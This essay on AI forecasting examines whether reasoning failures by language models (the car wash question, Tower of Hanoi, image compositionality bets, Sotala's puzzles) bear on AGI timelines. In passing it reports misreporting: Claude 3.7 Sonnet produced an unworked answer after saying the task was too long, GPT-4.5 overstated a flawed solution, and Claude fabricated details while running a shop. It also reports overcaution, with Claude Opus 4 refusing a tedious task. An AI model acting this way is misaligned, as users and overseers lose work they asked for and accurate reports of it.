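|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.6 |
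| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | over 99.99% | 1.00 |

One view predicts ten times as many failures as the other, but once people have tried 100,000 questions, the existence of a failure can't help us choose between them. The real number of attempts is surely far higher. Many real questions are variants of each other, so they aren't fully independent, but this only means that it takes more attempts for the ratio to reach 1.

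A sample fixed in advance is much more informative, because we also learn how many questions the model got right. Suppose a tester chooses 10,000 easy questions before seeing any answers, and the model fails ten. That result is about 1.2 million times as likely if the model's true failure rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.01%. If the model fails only one, the result is about 800 times as likely at the lower rate. So a failure that seems to favour the sceptics when it appears on social media would count heavily against them if it were the only one in a fixed sample.

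Researchers select failures too. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a benchmark of 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or to pay with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. But Wu and colleagues had tried each candidate question on a strong model and kept the ones it got wrong. If it solved a naturally worded question, they rewrote the question to hide the trap better. They say the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses rather than estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

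SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, has a milder form of the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark's designers wanted questions that were hard for the models of the time but fairly easy for people, so an early low score was close to guaranteed. Later scores are more informative because nobody chose the questions to defeat the later models. SimpleBench reports 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 83.7% for a group of nine people. Tabbit, a secondary source, reports 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Nine people are too few for a precise comparison, and companies may have trained on similar puzzles. Still, anyone who lengthened their timelines after the first score should have shortened them again after the later ones.

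### Whether the mistake reveals a missing understanding

A sceptic can accept all this arithmetic and still argue that the mistake is revealing. If an adult sincerely told you to walk to the car wash and leave the car at home, you would wonder whether they knew what a car wash was, no matter how many other questions they had answered correctly or how you had come to ask that one. The sceptic concludes that a model that makes such a simple mistake has no internal picture of the situation, and that its correct answers elsewhere come from matching patterns.

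Selection explains why people noticed this question, but not why 42 of Opper's 53 models made the same mistake. Still, the mistake alone doesn't establish the sceptic's explanation. Given the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes explained correctly that the car must be at the car wash and sometimes recommended walking. A model that lacked the relevant knowledge would not keep producing the right explanation, so Gemini seems to have the knowledge but use it unreliably.

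Wu and colleagues argue for this second explanation. They took cases in which four models had noticed a trap but gone along with the plan anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the distracting task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. But the experiment didn't cover cases in which the models had raised no objection, so it can't rule out missing knowledge there. Those cases were more common for DeepSeek R1, which carried out the impossible task without objection in 60% of its answers and noticed the trap but complied in 16%.

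Better evidence would come from changing the situation and checking whether the answer changes with it. Somebody who understands why the car matters should say "drive" when they want it washed and "walk" when they only want to buy a gift card at the car wash. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions on this principle, with as few changed words as possible. They define a model's selectivity as

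S = P(C | the requirement applies) − P(C | it does not apply)

where C is the choice that the hidden requirement calls for, such as driving. A model that always says "drive" gets the car wash question right but has a selectivity of 0.

Of the ten models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest at 0.88 and Llama 4 Scout lowest at 0.41, while the human annotators scored 0.87. The best model could therefore tell the two situations apart about as well as attentive people, which is hard to explain if it did not represent them in some way. But the models chose correctly in only 73% of the cases that required bringing something along, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

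The sceptic's strongest evidence comes from another experiment by Li and colleagues, which varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. The distance should make no difference, because the car has to be there in every case. But the models' preference for walking fell as the distance grew, along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car only shifted the curve towards driving, so these models were treating a requirement as one consideration to weigh against the others. However, the experiment measured the models' preferences without letting them reason first, so the result may not apply to models that reason before answering.

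This weakness matters more for timelines than letter counting does, because research is full of unstated requirements. For example, a comparison between two AI models is invalid if one of them trained on the test questions, and the researcher will get no error message. An observer might think that widely used models had a 90% chance of still showing this weakness in mid-2026 if the long view is right, and a 75% chance if the short view is right. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which moves even odds to about 55% for the long view. The ratio would be much larger if the leading models of 2027, given plenty of time to reason, still failed on new pairs of questions that nobody had chosen for their difficulty.

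## The Tower of Hanoi test of reasoning models

The car wash question has one fixed difficulty, so a wrong answer doesn't show how hard a problem the model can solve. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which varied the difficulty by giving reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Many people took this as proof that language models would not lead to general AI. Critics soon found that the test itself had produced some of the failures.

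### The puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi is the best known of the four puzzles. It has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

Each extra disc roughly doubles the work. The largest of n discs can't move to the third peg until the other n − 1 are stacked on the middle one, and getting them there is itself a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n − 1 discs. The player then moves the largest disc once and brings the smaller ones back on top of it, which is the same smaller puzzle again. If T(n) is the minimum number of moves for n discs, then

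T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1

and T(1) = 1. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, always one less than a power of two, so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs need 1,023 moves: 511 to clear away the nine smaller discs, one for the largest, and 511 to put the smaller ones back.

In checker jumping, a row of red checkers swaps places with a row of blue ones. In river crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

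Shojaee and colleagues preferred puzzles to exam questions because the exams may have been in the models' training data. They noted that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human scores were higher in 2025.

### The collapse in accuracy

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested five reasoning models: two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also stuck in Pokémon Red at the time. Each model made 25 attempts at each number of disks. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. An answer counted only if every move was legal and the last one solved the puzzle.

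On small puzzles, ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. On large ones, both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time and the eight-disc puzzle hardly ever.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy also did not improve when Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt.

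In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating". He thought it confirmed what he had argued since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but break down outside it. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that first-year students routinely solve it. If Claude and o3 could not, he wrote, the chances that such models would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) seemed "truly remote".

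### Answers too long to write

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote. It objected that the models had run out of room. A move takes about ten tokens to write down, which gives these lengths:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
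| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The answer for 13 discs is too long to write out within a limit of 64,000 tokens. The original test included puzzles with 13 or more discs, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed them.

But Marcus's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* pointed out that the limit can't explain the failures at eight discs. The first version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven discs, suspiciously close to the observed collapse. The corrected version drops this assumption and concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. The Decoder reported that Lawsen had intended the comment as a joke. Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* treated this as settling the matter, but it doesn't quite, because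 some of the comment's objections were correct.

Lawrence Chan found a better explanation by reading what the models wrote. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (June 2025), Chan reports that with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try, calling ten discs "extremely tedious and error prone". Declining to do the work would explain why the models wrote less reasoning.

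*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether length was the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of it taking turns began to struggle at four discs, often moving the same discs back and forth without breaking a rule. Answer length and unwillingness therefore probably explain much of Claude's failure at ten discs, but not all of the failures of models at eight.

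### Crossings with no solution

The river-crossing objection was simpler. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle can be solved for at most five pairs of actors and agents. Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on six or more pairs with that boat size and marked them wrong for not solving the puzzle.

They dropped these cases from the revised paper but defended their conclusion, because the models had mostly failed at the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves. Claude typically made its first mistake around the fourth move.

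Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with only solvable cases. When the boat held four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across, in close to 200 moves. This took less planning than the number of moves suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, so adding pairs makes the puzzle longer but not harder. Still, the result shows that a 2025 model could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern was simple. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where solutions are few and hard to find.

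### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the programs worked, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure success rates precisely.

Marcus and Shojaee et al. replied with the same analogy. A teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. A student who types the integral into a computer hasn't shown that understanding, and neither has a model that writes a program for the Tower of Hanoi, since many such programs are on the web.

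The reply is reasonable as a point about what models understand, but much weaker as a point about when AI will transform the world, because no company would make an automated researcher do long calculations without code. Chan asks why we should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots can run code. As with Gemini's pathfinders in Pokémon, tools that a model can write for itself should count in its favour.

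Shojaee and colleagues also asked how a model that can't reliably carry out a series of steps could be expected to write complex code. The question was sensible in 2025, but the two abilities have turned out to be less closely connected than they assumed. Claude could write a program to solve the puzzle when it could not list the moves, and 17 months later Alpöge used a newer Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

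### Which findings survived

The drop in accuracy is real. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) again found a limit of roughly seven or eight discs for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 when they had to give the whole solution at once. Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning "collapsed" or small mistakes added up.

One wrong move spoils the whole answer, so even an accurate model will fail if the list of moves is long enough. Suppose Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle (127 moves) 75% of the time. If it had the same small chance of a mistake at every move, it should have solved the eight-disc puzzle (255 moves) about 56% of the time (0.75^(255/127)). It almost never did, which is a sharper decline than constant, independent errors would produce.

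Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that the errors are not independent. At each step, a model has to pick out a few relevant tokens from everything written so far, and it does so slightly imprecisely. The imprecision grows with the length of the text until it tips the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. If the second is 2, the formula reduces to

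A = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at 31 moves, 46% at 127, 14% at 255 and 1% at 1,023. A model with a slight weakness that never changes would thus seem to hit a wall.

Raju and Netrapalli tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models an explicit rule for every move and shuffled the disc labels so that memorised solutions would be useless. Accuracy fell as it had in the Apple test, and the formula fitted the decline well. The fit doesn't prove the mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many declines. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. But the fit does show that a collapse of reasoning isn't needed to explain the data.

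Accumulated errors can't explain everything either. In the eight-disc puzzle, the models' first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. The first 127 moves of the shortest solution are the seven-disc puzzle with a different target peg, and Claude could usually solve seven discs. So its errors began earlier when the whole task was longer. Chan's observation that models rush their answer once a task looks too long would explain this.

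The finding that supplying an algorithm doesn't help the models has held up less well. Critics suggested that the algorithm made no difference because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the experiment with checker jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no benefit. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle works by trying moves and undoing the bad ones, which takes much more work than carrying out a known list of steps.

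### How newer models perform

In *LEAD*, a study from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied a proper rule for choosing each move. When they asked o4-mini for one move at a time, its error rate was at most 8% at any step, for up to 12 discs. That is far too high to complete the 4,095 moves that 12 discs require, but low enough for voting to work. If the software keeps asking for each move until one answer is five votes ahead, and the errors are independent, it will choose a wrong move about once in 200,000 steps. Pushkin and Abbé describe a 2025 system by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues that used this kind of voting to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi without a mistake.

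Voting fails at checker jumping because the errors are concentrated in a few hard steps. At some of these steps, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped one checker from a long row of the same colour. Adding votes there makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé got past these steps by having the model predict eight moves ahead and comparing predictions made from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour 76% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 of each, or 323 moves, 80% of the time.

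Results without such help are mixed. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved 73% of the Tower of Hanoi problems alone and 91% with a planning system around it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) still describes a sharp collapse in performance as discs are added. *Lost in Context* (July 2026) used the puzzle to study "context anxiety", meaning changes in how models behave when a task involves a lot of text. All these tests came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show how many discs the best current models can manage in one answer.

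### When the test may have caused the failure

An observer who read the Apple paper in June 2025 could not yet know which failures came from the test. Let t be the probability that the test was set up so that any model would fail it, and let f be the probability of failure if the test was fair. Then on either view of timelines

P(F) = t + (1 − t)f

Suppose that, on a fair test, failure had a probability of 0.9 on the long view and 0.3 on the short view. The likelihood ratio would be 3, and an observer who started at even odds would move to 75% for the long view. Now suppose the test had a 50% chance of being broken, and that a broken test always produces failure. The probability of failure becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 on the long view and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 on the short view. The ratio drops to 1.46, and the observer should move only to 59%. At a 90% chance of a broken test, the ratio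 would be 1.06.

Once the critics had examined the test, observers could use a different t for each result. River crossing with six pairs and a boat for three is impossible, so t is 1 and the failure is no evidence. With three pairs, the puzzle has a short solution, so t is close to 0. For Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, t is somewhere in between, because the answer fits easily within the output limit but a model may not have attempted the full solution. Dismissing the whole paper because of the impossible crossings is a mistake, as is accepting all of it, because both ignore these differences.

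The figure of 0.3 also favoured the sceptics, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had expected such failures into early 2026. If failure on a fair test had a probability of 0.85 on the short view, the ratio is only 1.06, even if the test is certainly sound.

### People and long puzzles

Marcus admits that many people also fail with eight discs. He answers that we invented computers because people are bad at long, tedious calculations, and that AGI ought to combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. Chan thinks that is the wrong standard. Chan almost certainly could not write out 1,023 moves without an error, and would write a program instead.

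Part of the disagreement is about what it means to solve the puzzle. mathbabe's *We should not describe LRMs as thinking* (2025) describes giving it to a 16-year-old, who took about three minutes to find a method that works for any number of discs. mathbabe meant this as a contrast with AI, but Claude could state the method too. The comparison does favour the teenager on originality, because the teenager worked the method out, while Claude had presumably read it many times. But the teenager did not have to list the moves, so the comparison doesn't show which of them would make fewer mistakes in a 255-move solution.

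The fact that people also fail at the puzzle only partly excuses the models. People working without paper fail mostly because they lose track of the discs, but a reasoning model can write down the position after every move and look back at it, which is something like having paper. A patient person with a pencil could probably solve the puzzle with eight discs. A 2025 model that tried and failed was therefore worse than a careful person at following a simple procedure for a long time.

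How much this matters for automating AI research depends on whether the model recognises its limits and responds sensibly. Writing a program is sensible, and refusing is at least honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour is more worrying, because it tended to explain that the list was too long to work out and then supply one anyway in the requested format. A research assistant that did the same with experimental results would be worse than useless, because somebody would have to check everything it reported.

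## A bet that larger models would fix image errors

Marcus, who called Apple's paper devastating, had been publishing lists of easy questions that language models got wrong since early 2020. By 2022, newer models were getting many of those questions right. The blogger Scott Alexander expected this to continue, and in June 2022 he bet a reader $100 that image generators would overcome one of their best-known weaknesses within three years.

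### The terms

OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Its pictures usually contained the right objects but often combined them wrongly. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut wore the lipstick. DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality, the ability to work out a phrase's meaning from its parts and how they fit together. Marcus wrote that there would be no AGI without it.

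Alexander had predicted that such problems would disappear after a few months of research. A reader called Vitor replied that they came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as building general AI. The two agreed to give the best image generator of 1 June 2025 five prompts:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth.
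2. In oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. As pixel art, a farmer with a red basketball in a cathedral.

The generator would make ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture was correct in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts.

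Ten attempts per prompt made the test much easier. A generator that gets each prompt right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one correct picture in ten, which gives it about a 77% chance of winning the bet.

### Why Alexander expected to win

In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander explained his confidence by going back to two of Marcus's lists of language model errors. The first, from January 2020, was about GPT-2. Given a prompt in which two trophies are on a table and another is added, GPT-2 said the total was five. It also completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". The second list came from *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), in which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2. In one of their examples, someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and GPT-3 continues the story with "You are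 now dead."

Alexander gave 15 of these prompts to a more advanced version of GPT-3. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported the results of giving the same 15 to GPT-4.

| Marcus's list | Prompts Alexander chose | Passed by the later GPT-3 | Passed by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of GPT-2 | 9 | 5 to 7 | 9 |
| Failures of GPT-3 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |

(The half point was for a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court. The later GPT-3 still sent the lawyer there in it, but recognised that this was not normal.)

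From this record, Alexander concluded that an error in today's model is weak evidence about what models will do in the next few years. He did not conclude that Marcus was wrong about intelligence. Critics could still correctly say that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, understood nothing even if someone fixed one of its silly habits. But Alexander argued that none of Marcus's examples had identified the missing ability, because later models got them right without any obvious change of approach.

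Alexander added an argument about size in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). GPT-2 had about a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-3 had about a hundred billion. The human brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, though Alexander called this figure irresponsible. If it is roughly right, GPT-3 was a thousand times smaller than a brain. We should then have expected it to reason badly whether or not a larger version would reason well, so its errors would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, while the later version of GPT-3 scored 63%.

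### An early claim of victory

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three of the five prompts: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google did not allow Imagen to draw people, so the images showed robots instead.

Surge AI, a company that employs people to judge AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine approved the best cat picture, but the ten split evenly over whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that only the cat had clearly passed. It also asked 20 raters to compare Imagen's pictures with new ones from DALL-E 2, and they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on the other two. This suggests much less progress than Alexander thought.

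In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds* (2022), Marcus objected to Alexander's method. He argued that five prompts were too few, that ten attempts at each were too many, and that Alexander had tried several models and reported a win for the best. A larger test called Winoground already existed, in which a model has to match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order. People scored about 90%, and the models its designers tested did little better than chance. Google had not responded to an offer to help test Imagen on it.

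Alexander retracted his claim but maintained that Imagen was some evidence that ordinary progress could improve compositionality. Many forecasters still expected him to win soon. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023, but none did. In January 2024, Surge AI passed DALL-E 3 on only two prompts, the cat and the farmer. None of its ten llamas had a bell on its tail, and none of its ten ravens had a key.

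### The settlement

The later checks, most of which Alexander describes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), went as follows:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, later cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
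| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

The count for Imagen 3 is disputable too. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader's test, counted four of the five prompts as successes and only the raven prompt as a failure.

GPT-4o did much better than the bet required, getting all five prompts right on the first attempt. A generator that was right 10% of the time would do that once in 100,000 tries. So the models' improvement was real, but took far longer than the few months Alexander first predicted.

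The bet was about a date, not model size, so it can't show that size alone fixed the errors. OpenAI had also changed how its models make pictures. But for timelines, how soon developers fix an error matters more than whether they use a bigger model or a better method.

Vitor thought the problem was as hard as general AI. GPT-4o passed the test without being general AI, so either Vitor was wrong about the difficulty or five prompts were a poor test of it. Either way, passing is weak evidence about how close general AI is. Suppose an observer in 2022 considered the short and long views equally likely, and gave Alexander a 90% chance of winning if the short view was right and a 75% chance if the long view was right. His win should have lowered their confidence in the long view from 50% to 45%, while a loss would have raised it to 71%.

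### Marcus's reply

Marcus had replied to *My Bet* straight away, in *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022). He accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but thought that the general problems remained. He and Davis had sorted their examples into types, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he saw no sign that any model had solved one of these. (Kaj Sotala later went further and argued that such successes count for nothing.)

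Marcus also relayed a good objection from Davis to Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only questions that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer model had started to get wrong. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) gives all 157 tests behind the second list. When Davis reran the questions from the magazine article, he found some new errors and a much smaller improvement than Alexander had.

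Retesting only failures can even show improvement where there is none, because most of these models' answers are partly random. Suppose the older model would have got 40% of the 15 failed prompts right if asked again. It would have appeared to improve from 0% to 40% without changing. But chance doesn't explain everything, because at that rate the older model would get ten or more right only about 3% of the time, and all 15, as GPT-4 did, about once in a million attempts.

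A perfect score could also come from training on the answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (March 2022) noted that GPT-3 now gave the same sensible answer every time to a question it had once answered bizarrely, and suggested that OpenAI was patching known errors. Alexander had checked for this by asking a similar question alongside each of Marcus's, and found no sign of it. One reader of the GPT-4 post reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the blog posts OpenAI might have trained on contained GPT-3's wrong answers, not better ones. These checks were small and informal, but they make patching an unlikely explanation for most of the improvement.

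Marcus offered a bet of his own that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Their real disagreement was about whether the existing approach could lead to general AI. According to *Gary Marcus*, a page of extracts from Alexander's blog, Marcus put the chance of reaching AGI without another paradigm shift at 10%, and Alexander put it at 40%. Both estimates are compatible with the next release fixing any particular blunder.

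The argument resumed after the 2025 settlement. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus showed GPT-4o making new mistakes, mostly with the parts of objects and their labels. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* (2025) that his post had already covered this. That post had included a harder prompt, which GPT-4o got wrong, asking for a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper, and a raven holding a key.

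*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) is more informative than either man's examples because it retested earlier failures. In November 2024, ChatGPT could not draw 11 of the requested pictures in three tries. By July 2025, GPT-4o could draw seven of them, including a rabbit with four ears, and its mistakes on the rest were mostly smaller. It also failed a new prompt. Both men were partly right, since most of the old errors were gone within eight months but new ones were still easy to find.

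Critics are often accused of moving the goalposts when they find new errors. One commenter on the GPT-4 post defended the practice, arguing that nobody has an exact definition of human flexibility, so we can only keep looking for important abilities that models lack. New errors are reasonable evidence that AI isn't general yet, but much weaker evidence that it won't be general soon, because a critic could find them every year until the year before general AI arrived. Another commenter replied that if some types of problem will stay hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark on which models keep failing.

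### Errors that last

Alexander's rule that errors disappear within a year or two has its own selection problem. Errors that nobody has fixed are easy to leave out, because they make less of a story than errors that a later model corrected.

Two important weaknesses have persisted. Marcus and Davis complained in 2020 that GPT-3 made things up fluently, and in 2025 Claude still invented a colleague and a payment account while running Anthropic's shop. Models also remain vulnerable to people who try to make them fail. In early 2023, Marcus pointed to attacks on KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, and vending agents were still vulnerable in mid-2026.

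An error that persists through several generations of models is better evidence for long timelines than one that has just appeared. Developers may not have tried to fix a new error yet. Each later generation gives them another chance, with more computing power and better methods, and if progress is fast, they should usually succeed.

Suppose an error had a 95% chance of appearing in some model if the long view is right and a 90% chance if the short view is right. Suppose also that each new generation has a 30% chance of fixing it on the long view and a 50% chance on the short view. The chance that it survives a generation is then 0.7 or 0.5, so each survival multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.4. An observer who started at even odds would move as follows:

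| What the observer has seen | Combined likelihood ratio | Long view |
|---|---|---|
| The error appears | 1.06 | 51% |
| It survives one new generation | 1.48 | 60% |
| It survives two | 2.07 | 67% |
| It survives three | 2.90 | 74% |
| It survives four | 4.06 | 80% |

If the first new generation had fixed the error, the probability of the long view would have fallen to 39%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why it is a mistake to react strongly to a new error and then ignore whether later models fix it, which is the stronger evidence.

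The calculation assumes that developers need to fix the error to make progress. Some errors may last because they are hard to fix and AI can become very useful without fixing them. Suppose there is a 20% chance, on either view, that an error is of this kind and will survive all four generations. The probability that the error survives then rises from 0.24 to 0.39 on the long view and from 0.06 to 0.25 on the short view. The combined ratio drops from 4.06 to 1.66, so the observer should give the long view a probability of 62% instead of 80%. For an automated AI researcher, vulnerability to attackers could well be such an error, but a tendency to make up results probably isn't.

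Whether an error seems to persist also depends on how broadly we describe it. "GPT-3 thinks grape juice is poisonous" no longer applies once a model gets the juice right, but "language models make things up" stays true even if they do so a hundred times less often. Persistence counts as much as it does in the table only if the error stays about as common from one generation to the next. Claude kept getting stuck in Pokémon Red for more than a year, which was evidence of this kind as long as new models got no further than old ones.

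Even Alexander did not expect embarrassing errors to disappear quickly. In 2022, he gave a 66% chance that by 2030 somebody would release a language model that made few or none of them on practical reasoning problems. His forecast therefore allows for some such errors in 2026, and critics would need a more specific prediction to count them against him. The GPT-4 post proposed that Marcus make one by writing a new set of prompts that made GPT-4 look foolish and would mostly still work on GPT-5.

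## Kaj Sotala's argument from simple reasoning failures

In April 2025, Kaj Sotala posted *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (Sotala, 2025), which collects simple tasks that leading models got wrong. Sotala argued that these failures were strong evidence that the current approach would not lead to AGI without new breakthroughs. Critics who publish such lists usually have to defend their argument when a later model gets the questions right, and Sotala tried to do this in advance. Sotala wrote that AI companies might fix the failures as soon as they read about them, and that if a future model did every task perfectly, that would be no evidence at all that it could reach AGI.

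Sotala noted that most forecasts of five years or less seemed to assume that AI needed no such breakthroughs. His post is therefore an argument against those forecasts, and probably the most complete one based on simple failures.

### What the models got wrong

Sotala's first example was a sliding puzzle. Six named pieces sit on a board of nine squares, leaving three gaps, and a piece can move into a gap directly beside, above or below it. He asked five models for the smallest number of moves needed to get from one arrangement to another.

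| Piece | Starting square | Target square | Fewest possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Top left | Centre | 2 |
| Leaf | Top middle | Bottom left | 3 |
| Bell | Middle left | Bottom right | 3 |
| Snake | Centre | Top left | 2 |
| Star | Middle right | Top middle | 2 |
| Flower | Bottom middle | Top right | 3 |

The last column adds up to 15, so any solution needs at least 15 moves, and an online solver found one with exactly 15.

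Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, failed to track the board correctly. Its seventh move took Snake to a square Snake already occupied, and Snake and Star repeatedly disappeared and reappeared in later diagrams. When Sotala asked about the move, Claude reworded the description but left in an illegal move. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally at least once, though GPT-4.5 described its 30-move solution as "carefully reasoned and optimized".

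But Claude solved the puzzle when Sotala asked differently. He first asked how to find the shortest solution to a puzzle of this kind, and Claude named a suitable algorithm. When he then gave it the same board, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution.

Sotala also quoted a user who had repeatedly beaten OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe in one conversation. The user won each time with a fork, which threatens two winning lines at once, and o1 did not learn to prevent it even when encouraged to try something new. In the last game, o1 found the right reply. The user then set up another fork instead of blocking o1's line, and o1 conceded when it was one move from winning.

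Other examples came from Sotala's everyday use of the models. He told several of them to act as a coach and ask exactly one question at a time. Claude and every version of GPT up to 4o kept asking more than one at a time, though GPT-4.5 seemed to follow the instruction in a brief test.

When writing fiction, Claude gave a child of two or three the thoughts of someone older. When it was shown the scenes in a new conversation, it put the child's age between four and seven. It had federal agents with full legal powers pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital. In a story about people who live for centuries, it gave a young character "decades" of experience. In another story, a character touched an item in the pocket of a jacket she had left in a closet.

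### A stored pattern in place of the problem

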